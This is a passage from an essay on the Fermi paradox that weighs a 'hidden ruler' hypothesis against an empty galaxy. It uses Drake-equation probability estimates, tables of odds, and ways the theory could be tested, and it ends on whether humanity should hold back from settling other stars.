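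As a toy example, suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

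Realistic ranges for the parameters of the Drake equation give a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. The median number of civilisations in the Galaxy is 0.32, but the mean is 27 million because a few very optimistic combinations of parameter values dominate it.

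The silence then raises both figures, by an amount that depends on which part of it one uses.

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy that uses most of its starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

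Only the last row is close to certain, and a hidden ruler would undermine that row because the ruler's outposts could be here without our noticing. The paper allows for a systematic failure to recognise other civilisations. If there is a 10% chance of such a failure, the 99.6% falls to about 90%.

The paper does not refute the hidden ruler, but it removes the main reason for proposing one. If the Galaxy had a 52% chance of being empty to begin with, its silence needs little explanation. The weak point is the origin of life, for which the paper uses a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. Lane thinks recent findings in biology make it much more likely that life begins easily and becomes complex. Finnveden notes that the paper also draws no special conclusion from our existence. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption will give far less weight to the extremely low rates of life that make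 an empty galaxy so likely.

Ivliev argues for an empty neighbourhood from the other direction, by asking what an old civilisation would do. His "quiet expansion filter" concerns a particular threshold, at which a civilisation has industry in space that AI can run, repair and extend without supplies from home. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. Beyond it, he thinks, some civilisation would surely send out cheap probes, if only as insurance against disaster at home. He sees four possible reasons why we have not found any:

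- No civilisation that passed the threshold arose near enough to reach us.
- Such civilisations spread much more thinly than expected.
- Their probes are here but too hard to detect.
- Some social or ethical rule stops every civilisation from sending them.

Ivliev prefers the explanation that there are no old civilisations, because the alternatives seem to require many independent societies to hide or show restraint at once. This objection is weaker against a hidden ruler, since one civilisation could hide its own probes and prevent anyone else from sending any. But a hidden ruler still requires P1 to P5 all to be true, while an empty neighbourhood requires only one difficult step between dead matter and industry in space. I would need evidence to abandon Ivliev's simpler explanation.

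### What would count against a hidden ruler

A theory designed to explain an empty sky is hard to test, but it can be tested. The numbers in the table are only illustrations. The starting odds are 10 to 1 that we are alone. The table assumes that if there is a ruler, one suitable planet in ten has life. If we are alone, there is a 50% chance that life is equally common but intelligence is rare, and a 50% chance that life is so rare that all those planets are dead. The table also assumes that a search of the Solar System would have a 5% chance of finding a ruler's machines, and that a ruler would stop 95% of interstellar probes.

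| Observation | Odds that we are alone rather than under a ruler |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 to 1 |
| A careful search of the Moon and asteroids finds no machines | 10.5 to 1 |
| A survey of 50 suitable planets finds life on at least one | 5 to 1 |
| A survey of 50 suitable planets finds no life | About 1,000 to 1 |
| Our first interstellar probe reaches another star and reports back | At least 200 to 1 |

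Searching the Solar System hardly matters in this comparison, because a dominant civilisation that hides well would probably escape the search. Such a search is a much better test of Ivliev's quiet civilisations, which have no special reason to hide. He recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits where a small object could last for a very long time.

We can learn more by looking for life on other planets. A ruler that intervenes only late in a world's development leaves living worlds alone, so there should be plenty of them, and a long run of dead ones would suggest that there is nobody to rule. In a popular summary of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg similarly says that even a little new information can shift our beliefs.

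If the ruler kills, listening for neighbours at our own stage is a poor test of whether it exists. Suppose the Galaxy produces 1,000 civilisations over 5 billion years and each spends 1,000 years between its first radio signal and the trigger. On average, 0.0002 civilisations would be in that stage at any moment, so even a perfect search would almost certainly find nobody. If the ruler only caps its subjects and they survive indefinitely, nearly all of them should still be there. The nearest would typically be about 1,400 light-years away, close enough for instruments like ours to detect a planetary radar beam that happened to point at us. Centuries of listening without success would therefore count against a ruler of this kind.

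A loud civilisation nearby would be the clearest evidence that there is no ruler, because the purpose of the policy is to prevent one. Using SIA, Olson calculates that the chance of at least one being visible somewhere in the universe is 1 − v³, where v is expansion speed as a share of light speed. This is 87.5% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine-tenths. But most of these would be very far away, and seeing one in a distant galaxy would show only that the ruler's region does not extend that far.

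The most direct test is to cross the trigger by sending a probe to another star. If it arrived without interference, that would rule out most versions of the theory that have survived so far. One lost probe would prove little. But if half of all attempts would fail anyway, five losses in a row would bring the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of a ruler, provided the losses did not share a cause such as a design fault. A defender who moved the trigger later still, perhaps to the tenth colony, would have to give up most of P2 and P3, because a ruler that allows ten colonies has let its rival scatter beyond easy reach.

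### Silence or restraint

The review *Fermi's Paradox* argues that the correct explanation of the silence is certain to tell us something about humanity's future. The possible explanations also imply conflicting strategies. In a dark forest it makes sense to stay quiet for as long as possible, but if we are alone, silence achieves nothing. Ivliev places the dangerous period before a species can build self-sustaining industry in space, which is a reason to get through it carefully and then spread out. Under a hidden ruler, the danger begins at about the time a species gains that ability.

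Whether humanity should hold back depends on how likely a ruler is to destroy us for expanding. Suppose settling other stars is worth 100 to humanity, staying around the Sun is worth 20, and extinction is worth 0. Expanding is then the better choice unless the chance of being destroyed for it is above 80%. If the two theories are the only options, the decision depends on the dispute about imaginary people in closed rooms, because that chance is 9% under SSA, so we should go, and 91% under SIA, so we should stay.

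Instead of staying at home for ever, a civilisation could send a single small probe. This would put much less at risk than a fleet of settlers if the ruler only disables such attempts, but it would be just as dangerous if the ruler kills at the first launch. Staying at home is also risky, since a disaster around one star could end a species that lives nowhere else.

Restraint would also be harder to keep up than silence. In a dark forest, other civilisations might never notice a species that stopped transmitting soon enough, and they might miss a few careless broadcasts. Going quiet would not hide us from a ruler already watching from inside the Solar System. Nobody would have told us the ruler's rule, and the ruler would learn of every launch, so a single company or government could break the rule for everyone by launching one probe.
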